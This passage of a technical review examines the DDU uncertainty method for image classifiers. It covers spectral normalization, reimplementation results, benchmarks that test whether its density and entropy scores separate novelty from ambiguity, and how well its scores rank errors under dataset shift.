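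This experiment is a limited test of DDU. The theory supporting spectral normalization mostly concerns convolutional residual networks, and a small network for digits might respond differently. The experiment also can't explain the five-point gain on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. But it does show that tighter normalization does not necessarily improve detection.

The settings that researchers choose in practice are also loose. Postels and colleagues chose 6 for DDU on MNIST and 7 on CIFAR-10 by minimizing the loss on held-out familiar images. If these are upper limits on the stretch of each layer, as in DDU's original code, they are even looser than the limit of 3 used for Dirty-MNIST, which was already too high for the distance bound to hold. For DUQ, which penalizes steep or flat gradients instead of normalizing weights, the same procedure selected a penalty of zero. Tuning only on familiar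 images is unlikely to select strong regularization, because any benefit would appear only on novel images.

Spectral normalization also adds computing time. On a ResNet-50, Postels and colleagues measured 2.26 milliseconds per image in training for DDU and 1.14 for an ordinary softmax network. At inference, DDU took 0.49 milliseconds per image and the softmax network took 0.36. Their table gives identical times for DDU and another spectrally normalized method, so one entry may be a copy of the other, but they report a similar increase in training time for SNGP. The slower training may not matter to a user who trains a network once, but it is harder to justify in active learning, which retrains the network after every batch of new labels.

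### A reimplementation with much lower scores

Postels and colleagues also wrote their own version of DDU and tested it on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC, averaged over five training runs, was 66.3% on SVHN and 63.8% on CIFAR-100. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty reported 97.86% and 91.34%.

The low scores don't seem to come from a fault that affected the whole study. In the same comparison, SNGP scored 92.5% on SVHN and 86.1% on CIFAR-100. MIR, which also fits one Gaussian per class to the features, scored 91.6% and 84.0%, so Gaussian densities could work in this setup.

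The reimplementation of DDU differs from the original in many ways. According to its training details, it used a ResNet-18 with 100 features instead of a Wide-ResNet with 640. It also used a different optimizer, dropout and a looser spectral normalization limit of 7. It scored each image by the highest density under any single Gaussian instead of the sum over all of them, though this alone should rarely change the ranking much, because one class usually dominates the sum. On CIFAR-10, it also reportedly trained the Gaussians in batches for 100 passes, whereas the original computes their means and covariances directly.

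We can't tell from the comparison which of these differences caused a gap of almost 30 points. The reimplementation may simply contain a mistake. But it used spectral normalization, and its density still did far worse than the original paper's density without spectral normalization, which scored 96.08% and 90.94%. A network can therefore have the recommended regularization and still produce a poor density score, so anyone who adopts DDU should test it on their own novel images before relying on it.

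### Removing the residual connections

Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, ran a cleaner test of residual connections than comparing a ResNet with a VGG. They compared a ResNet-18 without residual connections to an ordinary ResNet-18 and to an ordinary ResNet-18 with spectral normalization added.

They tested two other methods, not DDU itself. One, Natural Posterior Network (NatPN), closely resembles DDU and also measures novelty by feature density. It estimates this density with a normalizing flow, a trainable function that can represent more complicated shapes than a Gaussian. The other, Deterministic Uncertainty Estimator (DUE), applies a Gaussian process to the features, much as SNGP does.

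In their simplest experiment, Charpentier and colleagues drew two groups of points, one for each class, that differed in horizontal position but had the same average height. Height doesn't help tell the classes apart, so a network can discard it. A point far above both groups might then get the same features as the training points and look familiar, which is called feature collapse. Networks with residual connections kept such points apart from the training points, and adding spectral normalization with a loose limit gave much the same result. Charpentier and colleagues therefore attribute most of the protection against feature collapse to the residual connections.

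This agrees with Mukhoti and colleagues' interpretation of their own results, and it comes from a better-controlled comparison. One would also expect it from the distance bound, because as the limit rises, spectral normalization restricts the layers less, until only the residual connections remain. A residual connection guarantees nothing by itself, but it gives the network a copy of its input, and training doesn't particularly push the network to cancel the parts that don't affect the labels.

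The results on images were less clear. Spectral normalization sometimes improved novelty detection for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a set of microscope images of tissue. The limits were again loose, 4 for DUE and 5 for NatPN, but Charpentier and colleagues also normalized the batch normalization layers, which DDU does not do. So batch normalization cancelling the limit probably doesn't fully explain the weak effect in DDU's own ablation.

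The two studies disagree about CIFAR-100. Mukhoti and colleagues found their largest gain from spectral normalization there, but only when the novel images came from Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset Charpentier and colleagues did not use. It would explain both results if the benefit depends on which novel images are used.

Networks with spectral normalization were also less accurate on altered versions of the training data, such as MNIST digits in colour. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that preserving features with no bearing on the label, such as colour, can introduce misleading correlations. A network that ignores colour can treat a red 4 like a grey one, while a network that preserves it gives them different features and may misclassify the red one. However, the difference in colour might be useful for detecting novelty, so whether a network should preserve it depends on whether the user wants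 the red 4 classified or flagged as unfamiliar.

Training the network to reconstruct its input did not solve the problem either. Charpentier and colleagues found that features could still collapse completely in the experiment with two groups of points. On images, stronger reconstruction improved NatPN's detection on MNIST but not on CIFAR, so the positive trend that Postels and colleagues found for MIR on MNIST may not extend to photographs.

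### Changes with larger effects than spectral normalization

Charpentier and colleagues also varied how they trained NatPN, which network they used and how they estimated the density. The table shows four of these changes for networks trained on CIFAR-100. Each number is the AUROC of the epistemic score, averaged over five sets of novel images.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Train the features and the density estimator together instead of one after the other | 53.49 | 63.94 |
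| Use a more flexible normalizing flow | 50.95 | 72.85 |
| Pretrain a ResNet-50 on ImageNet instead of CIFAR-100 | 76.91 | 89.08 |
| Use a ResNet-50 instead of a ResNet-18 | 81.79 | 89.08 |

Each of the four changes had a larger effect than spectral normalization had on density anywhere in the DDU ablation. The averages make detection look easier than it was, because nearly every network scored 100% on one of the five sets, which consists of house numbers with pixel values far outside the normal range. Without that set, the first row would be 41.87 and 54.93, and the lower score, from training the two parts one after the other, is worse than chance.

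That result may not apply to DDU, even though DDU also fits its density after training. Charpentier and colleagues attribute the poor results to the difficulty of training NatPN's flow on features that may have hundreds of dimensions, whereas DDU calculates its Gaussians directly. The large improvement from a more flexible flow supports their explanation. It also suggests that a more flexible density might improve on DDU's Gaussians, though the gain over a weak flow doesn't show that a strong flow would beat a Gaussian.

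The ImageNet result needs some caution because one of the novel sets, STL-10, consists of photographs from ImageNet, so the pretrained network may already have seen some of them. But the AUROC also rose on SVHN, which is unrelated to ImageNet, from 65.72% to 92.02%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, it rose only from 58.11% to 64.80%. Pretraining on a large and varied collection seems to give the network features that capture more kinds of difference, but not every kind.

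Detection failed badly in some cases. With a ResNet-18 trained only on CIFAR-100, NatPN scored 28.90% on CelebA, which means that in about 71% of pairs it rated a celebrity portrait as more familiar than a CIFAR-100 test image. Such a failure can be easy to miss when scores are averaged over several novel data sets, or when the benchmark includes only house numbers and Tiny-ImageNet.

Charpentier and colleagues also tried Swin, a transformer pretrained on ImageNet. Like other transformers, it has residual connections, but it was used without spectral normalization. Its average of 90.23% was the highest of the four networks, just ahead of EfficientNetV2 at 89.47%. But it scored 93.31% on the house numbers with extreme pixel values, where the other three reached 100%.

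The choice of prior mattered far less than any of these factors. A prior determines what a method predicts before seeing any data. Its closest counterpart in DUE is the kernel, the function that determines how similar two feature vectors are. Charpentier and colleagues tried five kernels on CIFAR-100, and the average AUROC varied only from 75.70% to 76.15%. For NatPN, changing the strength of the prior gave no consistent improvement. DDU has no such prior, and these results give little reason to add one.

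## Later tests of whether the two scores are independent

DDU's results on novel photographs don't show whether its two scores are independent. Testing that requires varying ambiguity and novelty one at a time and checking that only the matching score changes.

### What a fair test needs

Suppose a network learns from digits written with a thin pen, some of which could be either a 4 or a 9. It is then tested on digits written with either a thin pen or a thick marker. The thick digits are novel to the network, but they are still digits, so their ambiguity is well defined, unlike that of a shoe. The table gives the ideal result for each group. The last column shows a single score that adds one point for ambiguity and one for novelty.

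| Test digit | Feature density | Softmax entropy | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin pen, clear | high | low | 0 |
| Thin pen, ambiguous | high | high | 1 |
| Thick marker, clear | low | low | 1 |
| Thick marker, ambiguous | low | high | 2 |

The single score ranks ambiguous digits above clear ones and novel digits above familiar ones, so it would pass the usual test for each kind of uncertainty without separating the two. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They require each score to follow its own kind of uncertainty (consistency) and to be unaffected by the other kind (orthogonality), whereas most evaluations check only consistency.

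Density should have an AUROC close to 100% for telling thick digits from thin ones, and close to 50% for telling ambiguous thin digits from clear thin ones. For softmax entropy, the two values should be reversed.

Ensembles have particular trouble with digits that are both ambiguous and novel. If every network spreads its probability evenly over all ten digits, predictive entropy and expected entropy are both 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten classes. Mutual information is the difference between them, so it is zero however novel the input is. DDU computes density separately from entropy, so it can give such a digit both maximum entropy and very low density.

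DDU's decision rule does not use this advantage, because it labels such a digit only as novel. The rule can also work when the two scores are not independent, so a fair test should report both the raw scores and the rule's labels.

### Human votes, synthetic images and altered training sets

One way to measure an image's ambiguity is to ask several people to label it. For CIFAR-10H, 2,571 online workers gave 511,400 labels to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, or about 51 per image. ImageNet-ReaL has labels from several annotators for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The entropy of an image's labels serves as the reference for its ambiguity. If 26 people say "cat" and 25 say "dog", the entropy is 0.69 nats, compared with about 0.10 if only one of the 51 disagrees.

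Human votes can show whether softmax entropy picks out the photographs that people find ambiguous. But ambiguous photographs also tend to be rarer in the training set, so the votes don't separate ambiguity from novelty. If such a photograph gets a low density, the cause may be its ambiguity or its rarity, and only rarity should lower the density. The votes also depend on what the annotators know. Two people can disagree about the breed of a dog in a clear photograph because neither knows much about dogs.

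Researchers can control ambiguity directly by generating synthetic images. Weiss and colleagues did this in 2023, as Mukhoti and colleagues had done for Dirty-MNIST. A simpler example is a dataset in *probly* with 15,000 pictures of a single circle or ellipse in blue, red or green. Some have intermediate colours or shapes, so they fall between classes. Researchers could use a generator like this to fill all four rows of the table by leaving, for instance, large shapes out of the training set.

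The drawback is that these images are unrealistic. A purplish ellipse is ambiguous in a much simpler way than a photograph taken in fog. As with Dirty-MNIST, a network may respond to artifacts left by the image generator, and the ambiguous test images are also novel unless the training set contains similar ones.

A researcher can also alter the training set and keep the test images fixed. Removing training images should raise epistemic uncertainty and leave aleatoric uncertainty unchanged. Replacing some labels with random ones should raise aleatoric uncertainty and, except at extreme levels, leave epistemic uncertainty roughly unchanged. This design changes one cause at a time, which isn't possible with human votes. But random replacement makes every image about equally noisy, so it tests only the average level of a score. A score that gave all images the same value could pass if that value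 rose with the noise.

DDU would be awkward to test this way, because log densities from separately trained networks aren't comparable, small training sets make the covariance matrices singular, and wrong labels distort the Gaussians directly. It might be better to measure how often each network's density score flags new images from the training distribution as novel, with the threshold set on held-out data.

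Adding information about the same objects is another way to reduce ambiguity. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-Modal Data Acquisition* (Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for cases such as medical diagnosis, where a laboratory test may settle what a patient's record leaves unclear. When a prediction is too uncertain, the proposed procedure collects more labelled examples if the epistemic score is at least as high as the aleatoric one, and otherwise collects a new type of data.

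The problem with this as a test of independence is that a new type of data gives the model a new input space, in which the patient may be more or less unusual than before. The comparison also requires the two scores to be on the same scale, and DDU's are not. In the DDU paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, the average negative log density was more than a thousand times as large as the average entropy, so the comparison would nearly always lead to a request for more labels. The procedure's illustrations with hospital data use a deep ensemble, so they give no evidence about DDU.

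### DDU's results on 13 tasks

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared 19 methods on 13 tasks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. DDU was one of the 18 methods they could run on ImageNet. They started each method from a pretrained ResNet-50, trained it for 50 more passes through the data, and repeated the best configuration with five random seeds.

The novelty test used equal numbers of ordinary ImageNet photographs and photographs with fairly mild corruptions such as noise or blur. DDU's density had an AUROC of 67.5%, the lowest of all the methods, so it ranked an ordinary photograph as more novel than a corrupted one in about a third of pairs.

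The Mahalanobis detector by Lee and colleagues, which also fits Gaussians to features, did best, but it had an unfair advantage because it was the only method tuned on examples of the same corruptions at the same strength. Its lead disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues made the corruptions one level stronger. That advantage can't explain why DDU came last, since the other methods had no such examples either.

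ImageNet's size probably hurt DDU, which fits a separate covariance matrix to each class. At this scale, all of those matrices are singular. The Mahalanobis detector avoids this problem by sharing one matrix across all 1,000 classes. If the network was pretrained without spectral normalization, DDU also applied it only after the network had learned its features.

The task may have favoured other methods. Blur removes detail, so it can make a photograph more ambiguous as well as less familiar. A score based on class probabilities could therefore detect the corrupted photographs because they are harder to classify, even if it carried no information about novelty. Mucsányi and colleagues recognize a version of this problem. They don't use the human votes for more strongly corrupted images, because people might have voted differently on those images.

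For ambiguity, they measured the rank correlation between each method's score and the entropy of the ImageNet-ReaL votes. A correlation of 1 would mean that both ranked the photographs in the same order, although ties in the votes make a 1 impossible. Almost all methods scored between 0.37 and 0.46. DDU probably fell within or close to this range, because the only clear exception was the Mahalanobis detector, with a correlation near zero. DDU would then have a real but modest ability to find the photographs people disagree about, and no method did much better.

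Mucsányi and colleagues used DDU's density only to detect novelty. For every other task, including this one, they gave DDU whichever standard score, such as entropy, worked best. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but it tests only consistency. It doesn't show whether density also falls for ambiguous photographs, which one would need to know to call the scores independent.

Most methods also predicted errors about equally well, coming within 1.4 points of an ordinary network's AUROC at ranking wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones. When the classifier could decline its most uncertain cases, every method except the Mahalanobis detector averaged above 91% accuracy across all rates of declining. DDU's class probabilities are therefore about as useful for catching errors as those of other methods. But errors can come from either ambiguity or unfamiliarity, so these results provide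 little evidence about whether DDU separates the two.

### Correlated scores and what they prove

The best-known result from Mucsányi and colleagues is that the aleatoric and epistemic parts of the entropy decomposition are strongly correlated. They calculated this for 12 methods that produce a distribution over class probabilities, such as deep ensembles and MC dropout. The rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12 methods on CIFAR-10. The result does not cover DDU, which produces a single set of probabilities and a density.

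De Jong and colleagues object that such correlations do not prove failure. If ambiguous images also tend to be novel, even two perfect scores would be correlated. Suppose that out of 100 photographs, 80 are neither ambiguous nor novel, 10 are both, 5 are only ambiguous and 5 are only novel. Two perfect scores would have a correlation of 0.61. If the four groups were equally large, their correlation would be zero.

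The objection is correct, but it doesn't fully explain the ImageNet result. Mucsányi and colleagues anticipated the objection and estimated how much correlation is unavoidable by comparing the methods' epistemic scores with the entropy of the human votes. The highest value was 0.45, well below 0.78. This estimate could be too low, because errors in the epistemic scores and in the votes both weaken the correlation. Still, de Jong and colleagues go too far in claiming that a high correlation on ImageNet is a sign of a well-calibrated model, since it could equally come from two scores that measure the same thing.

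A low correlation doesn't prove success either, since two columns of random numbers would also have a correlation near zero. Each score must also measure what it is meant to measure. One pair of scores on ImageNet, similar in design to DDU's, partly meets this standard. Mucsányi and colleagues combined the Mahalanobis distance with the softmax entropy of an ordinary network and found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between the two. The distance was the best detector of corrupted photographs and was almost unrelated to human disagreement, while the entropy measured ambiguity about as well as other methods did.

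This is the most direct support on photographs for DDU's basic idea of taking one score from the features and the other from the class probabilities. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest it works because the two scores come from different parts of the network, and they note the similarity to DDU. But the Mahalanobis detector relies on extra steps and tuning data that DDU does not use, and DDU's density came last where the Mahalanobis distance came first.

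### Changing the size and the labels of the training set

De Jong and colleagues tested for independence by altering the training set. They trained networks on 1% to 100% of the data, then on all of it with 0% to 100% of the labels shuffled. They used CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST, a table of wine measurements and recordings of brain activity. The true uncertainties can't be observed, so they used the change in accuracy as a stand-in for whichever one they had altered.

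They ran these experiments on deep ensembles, MC dropout and two similar methods that average over several versions of a network, but not on DDU. With the entropy decomposition, the ensembles' epistemic score followed the amount of data closely, with a correlation above 0.95 on CIFAR-10. The aleatoric scores failed on orthogonality because they usually rose as the training set grew, when they should have stayed the same. Over all the datasets, their correlation with epistemic uncertainty was about 0.6. An alternative decomposition, which predicts a variance for each class score, did worse.

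The failure of the aleatoric scores matters for DDU, although the test did not include it. An ensemble's aleatoric score is the average of its networks' softmax entropies, and DDU uses the softmax entropy of a single network. If the average depends on the amount of training data, a single network's entropy probably does too. A likely reason is that a network can memorize a small training set and become confident about everything, including ambiguous images.

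Mukhoti and colleagues found no steady rise in DDU's entropy as the training set grew in their own, smaller experiment. The training schedules may explain the difference. De Jong and colleagues increased the number of passes as the training set shrank, so a network trained on 1% of the data made 100 times as many passes as one trained on all of it. The extra passes prevent undertraining but give the network more opportunity to memorize the data. Whether softmax entropy stays independent of epistemic uncertainty may therefore depend on how long the network trains.

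De Jong and colleagues also trained a deep ensemble on ImageNet from scratch. Its epistemic score was consistent and orthogonal, but its aleatoric score still changed with the amount of training data. They found that fine-tuned networks behave differently from networks trained from scratch. Mucsányi and colleagues tested DDU on ImageNet with a fine-tuned network, so their results may not show how DDU would perform if the network were trained with spectral normalization from the start.

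### Results from the probly benchmark

A newer benchmark, in *probly* (2026), compares DDU with more than 20 other methods. It uses a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and a pretrained ResNet-50 fine-tuned on ImageNet. The novel images are real pictures of unfamiliar things, not corrupted copies of familiar images. The sets labelled "near" resemble the training data, unlike those labelled "far". The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over three runs.

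| Training data | Novel images | Ordinary network | DDU density | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 87.2 | 89.9 | 90.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 91.2 | 93.5 | 92.8 |
| ImageNet | near | 77.7 | 68.1 | 78.3 |
| ImageNet | far | 77.9 | 79.8 | 82.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the results support the original paper's claim. One network with a feature density did about as well as ten networks, and the only methods that clearly beat it also train ten networks. This independent evidence is especially useful because Postels and colleagues got much lower scores with their reimplementation.

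On ImageNet, DDU still beat the ordinary network on far images, but it did almost ten points worse on near ones. The near sets include classes chosen for being easily confused with ImageNet's own, such as closely related animals. For these, an ordinary network's uncertainty between classes was a better sign of novelty than DDU's density. The singular covariance matrices may again be responsible, but the result also shows that density can fail on the novel images that are easiest to mistake for familiar ones.

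The practical guidance in *probly* recommends DDU as a sound alternative when an ensemble requires too much computation. The CIFAR-10 results justify this, but for a problem the size of ImageNet, the table suggests comparing DDU with an ordinary network first. Mucsányi and colleagues similarly warn about small datasets, because the ranking of methods changed substantially between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in nine of their 13 tasks.

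The benchmark also measured how well each method's uncertainty score identifies predictions to decline, using softmax entropy for DDU. Averaged over all rates of declining, accuracy on ImageNet was 92.8% for DDU and 92.7% for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10 it was 99.5% and 99.3%. DDU's changes to the network therefore don't seem to make softmax entropy less useful for this purpose, but they improve it only slightly.

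In active learning on CIFAR-10, choosing images by softmax entropy gave an average accuracy of 81.9% over the labelling rounds, compared with 81.4% for density and 79.4% for random choice. One might expect density to do better than entropy, because new labels can reduce only epistemic uncertainty. But CIFAR-10 has few ambiguous images, so choosing by entropy wastes few labels on them, and this result can't show how the scores would compare on a more ambiguous dataset.

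On one synthetic dataset of numerical measurements, density did far worse than random choice, at 69.3% against 87.5%. The network had 1,024 features, and the labelled set grew from only 100 to 1,600 examples in five classes, so the covariance matrices were probably never invertible. The network also had no residual connections. This result is more a reason to avoid using DDU with very little data than evidence about whether its two scores are independent.

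*probly* includes CIFAR-10H, ImageNet-ReaL and several other datasets with multiple human labels per image, but none of its experiments with such labels evaluate DDU.

### Whether the split holds beyond Dirty-MNIST

Tests on photographs support each of DDU's scores separately. Density detects many kinds of novel image when the training set has enough images per class, and class probabilities are moderately related to human disagreement. Neither finding shows that the scores are independent. The strongest evidence of independence is still the Dirty-MNIST result, where ambiguity hardly affected the density of digits that the network had trained on.

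These benchmarks do not show whether density stays high for ambiguous photographs. This could be tested with existing data by training DDU on CIFAR-10 and comparing the density of each test image with the entropy of its human votes in CIFAR-10H. A modest correlation would be hard to interpret, because ambiguous photographs are also rarer. But if ranking by density barely separated ambiguous photographs from clear ones, that would support the split between novelty and ambiguity in a way that Dirty-MNIST could not.

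A similar check on ImageNet could remove the photographs that annotators disagreed about from the familiar test set. If the density score marks ambiguous photographs as novel, its AUROC should then rise. If the AUROC stayed at about 68% on near images, confusion with ambiguity would not be the main reason for the poor result.

Testing the scores on images that are both ambiguous and novel would require new training. One could leave a recognizable group out of CIFAR-10, such as animals photographed against snow, train on the rest, and compare clear and ambiguous photographs from the omitted group. Density should be low for both, and softmax entropy should be higher for the ambiguous ones. If entropy didn't distinguish them, DDU could still flag the whole group as unfamiliar, but it couldn't identify which photographs would remain ambiguous after more training.

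## Behaviour under gradual dataset shift

Dataset shift changes the images while the classes stay the same. Fog, a smeared lens or a noisy sensor can make a photograph of a cat look unlike the training photographs, but it still shows a cat, and the network may still classify it correctly. Researchers can therefore use corrupted images to test whether a score detects corruption, by ranking corrupted images above clean ones, or detects errors, by ranking the network's wrong answers above its right ones.

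A score can be very good at detecting a shift and very bad at ranking errors, or the reverse. Suppose a test set has 50 clear but dim digits, all of which the network classifies correctly, and 50 ambiguous digits of normal brightness, half of which it gets wrong. If the ambiguous digits all have the same density and every dim digit has a lower one, density detects the dimming with an AUROC of 100%. But it ranks errors with an AUROC of 17%, because the dim digits get the highest uncertainty. If softmax entropy is low for all the dim digits and equally high for all the ambiguous ones, it ranks errors with an AUROC of 83%.

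*Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) argues that novelty detection, active learning and selective prediction may each need a different measure of uncertainty. In selective prediction, a classifier declines to answer its most uncertain cases, so the measure needs to rank errors as more uncertain than correct predictions. Gillis and Trappenberg also treat selective prediction as a separate task, and they give DDU their top rating only for detecting novel inputs.

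### Detecting corrupted photographs

CIFAR-10-C contains the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, motion blur and fog, each at five severity levels. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on clean CIFAR-10 images and measured how well each score separated corrupted images from clean ones. They averaged the AUROC over the kinds of corruption at each severity level. With all four networks they tried, DDU's density did better than softmax entropy and SNGP, and it often matched an ensemble.

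This agrees with DDU's results on novel photographs from other data sets, but it may not extend to larger problems. In the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, DDU came last at detecting mildly corrupted ImageNet photographs.

Neither experiment measured whether the network misclassified the images with low density. At mild corruption, it probably classified many of them correctly.

### Measuring how well a score ranks errors

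Postels and colleagues tested how well uncertainty scores rank wrong predictions above correct ones. They call this property calibration, but it differs from what ECE measures, because a density isn't a probability of being correct. They measured it with the AUROC, treating wrong predictions as the positive cases, and with a new metric, the relative area under the lift curve (rAULC).

To compute it, sort all N predictions from least to most uncertain. Let F(k) be the accuracy of the first k predictions and A the accuracy of all N. A random order would give an F(k) of about A for every k, so the lift, F(k)/A, shows how much better the score does than chance. The area under the lift curve is the average lift minus one:

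AULC = (1/N) · Σ F(k)/A − 1, summed over k from 1 to N.

The rAULC is this value divided by the AULC of a perfect order, which puts every right answer before every wrong one. A perfect order has an rAULC of 1, random orders average 0, and a score that tends to put wrong answers first has a negative rAULC. The table shows four possible orders of five predictions, three right and two wrong.

| Order, from least to most uncertain | Running accuracy, F(k) | AULC | rAULC | AUROC |
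|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, right, right, wrong, wrong | 1, 1, 1, 0.75, 0.60 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 100% |
| right, right, wrong, right, wrong | 1, 1, 0.67, 0.75, 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 83% |
| right, right, wrong, wrong, right | 1, 1, 0.67, 0.50, 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 67% |
| right, wrong, right, right, wrong | 1, 0.50, 0.67, 0.75, 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 67% |

The last two orders have the same AUROC but different rAULCs. In the last order, the second most confident prediction is wrong, which lowers the running accuracy early on. The rAULC therefore penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the AUROC does.

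### Results on corrupted photographs and simulated driving

Postels and colleagues ran this test on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on two segmentation tasks, where each pixel counts as a prediction. Cityscapes-C consists of street photographs with the same 15 kinds of corruption. CARLA-C consists of scenes from the CARLA driving simulator. The networks trained on midday scenes from four simulated towns. In the test scenes, the sun gradually moved from directly overhead to 5 degrees below the horizon, or the rain got heavier in four steps.

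The table gives the AUROC in percent, followed by the rAULC. Each figure pools clean and corrupted images of every severity.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Cityscapes-C | CARLA-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 78.2 / 0.708 | 76.2 / 0.596 | 81.5 / 0.737 | 85.4 / 0.818 |
| MC dropout | 86.6 / 0.829 | 81.8 / 0.726 | 84.6 / 0.785 | 84.3 / 0.730 |
| Ensemble | 85.0 / 0.833 | 82.4 / 0.713 | 83.5 / 0.751 | 86.3 / 0.812 |
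| SNGP | 83.3 / 0.766 | 78.8 / 0.623 | 83.3 / 0.759 | 85.3 / 0.813 |
| MIR | 79.0 / 0.697 | 72.6 / 0.514 | 72.9 / 0.564 | 74.4 / 0.619 |
| DDU density | 67.3 / 0.441 | 63.5 / 0.339 | 73.1 / 0.542 | 46.7 / −0.038 |

DDU's density had the lowest rAULC on all four tasks and the lowest AUROC on all but Cityscapes-C, where MIR's was 0.2 points lower. The CIFAR-10 result can't be due to a weaker classifier, because DDU's network was 88.4% accurate on clean images and the ordinary softmax network was 88.2% accurate.

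On the simulated driving scenes, feature density separated misclassified pixels from correctly classified ones no better than chance. Its AUROC was 46.7%, so in about 53% of pairs containing one of each, the misclassified pixel had the higher density.

Postels and colleagues say that SNGP was the only single-pass method that consistently beat softmax entropy. It did so on three of the tasks but was slightly behind on CARLA-C. SNGP is the only single-pass method they tested that takes its uncertainty from the predicted class probabilities, and they connect its better ranking to this.

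### Why density ranks errors poorly

Their main explanation is that features contain information irrelevant to whether the prediction is correct. For example, if a network's features encode brightness, a dim digit lowers the density but may hardly change the class scores. The density also stays high for a familiar ambiguous digit, which the network often gets wrong. Both effects cause some correct predictions to have lower density than wrong ones.

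Postels and colleagues argue more formally that the full distribution of features depends both on which images occur and on which weights the network might have learned. DDU models how features vary across images but keeps the weights fixed, so it ignores uncertainty about them. An ensemble covers some of this uncertainty by training several networks. This may help explain why ensembles do better than DDU, but not why softmax entropy does, because an ordinary softmax network also has only one set of weights.

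Their implementation of DDU probably also contributed to the low CIFAR-10-C score, because it did unusually badly at detecting novel images when trained on CIFAR-10. The test pools all severities, so a score can rank errors fairly well just by detecting corruption. Suppose half the images are clean, with 90% accuracy, and half are corrupted, with 50% accuracy. A score that separates the two halves perfectly but orders the images at random within each half still has an AUROC of 74% for ranking errors.

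The results for CIFAR-100 are harder to blame on the implementation, because the same version of DDU detected novel images reasonably well there. Its AUROC was 80.9% with SVHN as the novel set, compared with 74.1% for the ensemble. With CIFAR-10 as the novel set, its AUROC was 76.4%, the highest of the six methods tested. Yet it was the worst at ranking errors on CIFAR-100-C. This supports the explanation that density can respond to real differences between images that have little to do with errors.

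Not every feature density ranks errors this badly. Two other methods that fit Gaussians to features, MIR and DCU, did much better than DDU in the same comparison, although Postels and colleagues call the problem inherent to such methods. DCU first trains the network to recognize altered copies of the same image. On CIFAR-10-C, MIR and DCU had AUROCs of 79.0% and 79.4%, slightly above the 78.2% for softmax entropy. On CIFAR-100-C, they had 72.6% and 75.0%, slightly below the 76.2% for softmax entropy. DCU's network was more accurate than the others, so its figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, these results suggest that a good feature density ranks errors about as well as softmax entropy or somewhat worse, and that DDU's gap of 11 to 13 points below softmax entropy on these two tasks is unusually large.

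Softmax entropy can also fail under severe shift. In night scenes from CARLA, all the networks shown in the paper tended to label the sky as a building. The ordinary network was confident about the sky and uncertain mainly along the edges of objects. MIR's density, SNGP and MC dropout all gave higher uncertainty to wrong predictions like these. But over all the CARLA scenes, softmax entropy had an AUROC 11 points higher than MIR's, so this example isn't typical.

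### The same pattern in a large pretrained network

A similar contrast appears in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, a benchmark by Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022). They argue that novelty detection is a poor substitute for finding errors, because it rewards a score for flagging unusual images even when the classifier labels them correctly. There is also no clear point at which a blurred photograph becomes an outlier, but one can check whether the classifier labelled it correctly.

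The study did not test DDU, but it tested the closely related Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. It compared this distance with a simple softmax score, the probability of the predicted class. The measure was the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate among the images the classifier keeps, averaged over all thresholds for rejecting images. The table gives AURC in percent, and lower is better. When the test includes new classes, every prediction for an image from those classes counts as an error.

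| Training data | Shift | Softmax | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | corruptions | 0.98 | 1.60 |
| CIFAR-100 | corruptions | 6.90 | 8.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | unseen kinds of a known class | 7.00 | 15.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | new classes from Tiny-ImageNet | 20.8 | 18.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | new classes from Tiny-ImageNet | 25.5 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | new classes from SVHN | 45.6 | 47.0 |

Softmax did better whenever the correct label was one of the network's classes. The Mahalanobis distance usually did better on new classes, though not on house numbers. The rows aren't comparable, because the share of images that the network is bound to get wrong varies between them.

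Pretraining on a large image collection therefore didn't give the distance an advantage on corrupted images. This result comes from a different network, different code and a density method that detects novelty well, and it supports the explanation from Postels and colleagues. It is only indirect evidence about DDU, which uses a separate covariance matrix for each class and spectral normalization.

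Jaeger and colleagues also found a rounding problem that could by itself make a density score beat the softmax score. Large pretrained networks are often so confident that 32-bit arithmetic rounds their top probability to exactly 1, so predictions with different confidence become tied. On CIFAR-10, computing the transformer's softmax in 64-bit arithmetic raised its AUROC for ranking errors from 85.9% to 94.9%.

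### DDU on unshifted segmentation images

The original DDU paper reports a very different result for segmentation. Mukhoti and colleagues compared DDU with softmax entropy, MC dropout and an ensemble of three networks on Pascal VOC 2012, a collection of everyday photographs. They used validation images without added shift.

For a given threshold, the evaluation divides pixels into certain and uncertain and uses three measures. For example, out of 100 pixels, 80 might be classified correctly and certain, 5 correctly but uncertain, 5 incorrectly but certain, and 10 incorrectly and uncertain.

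- The share of certain pixels that are right is 80 out of 85, or 94%.
- The share of wrong pixels that are uncertain is 10 out of 15, or 67%.
- The share of all pixels that are either right and certain or wrong and uncertain is 90%.

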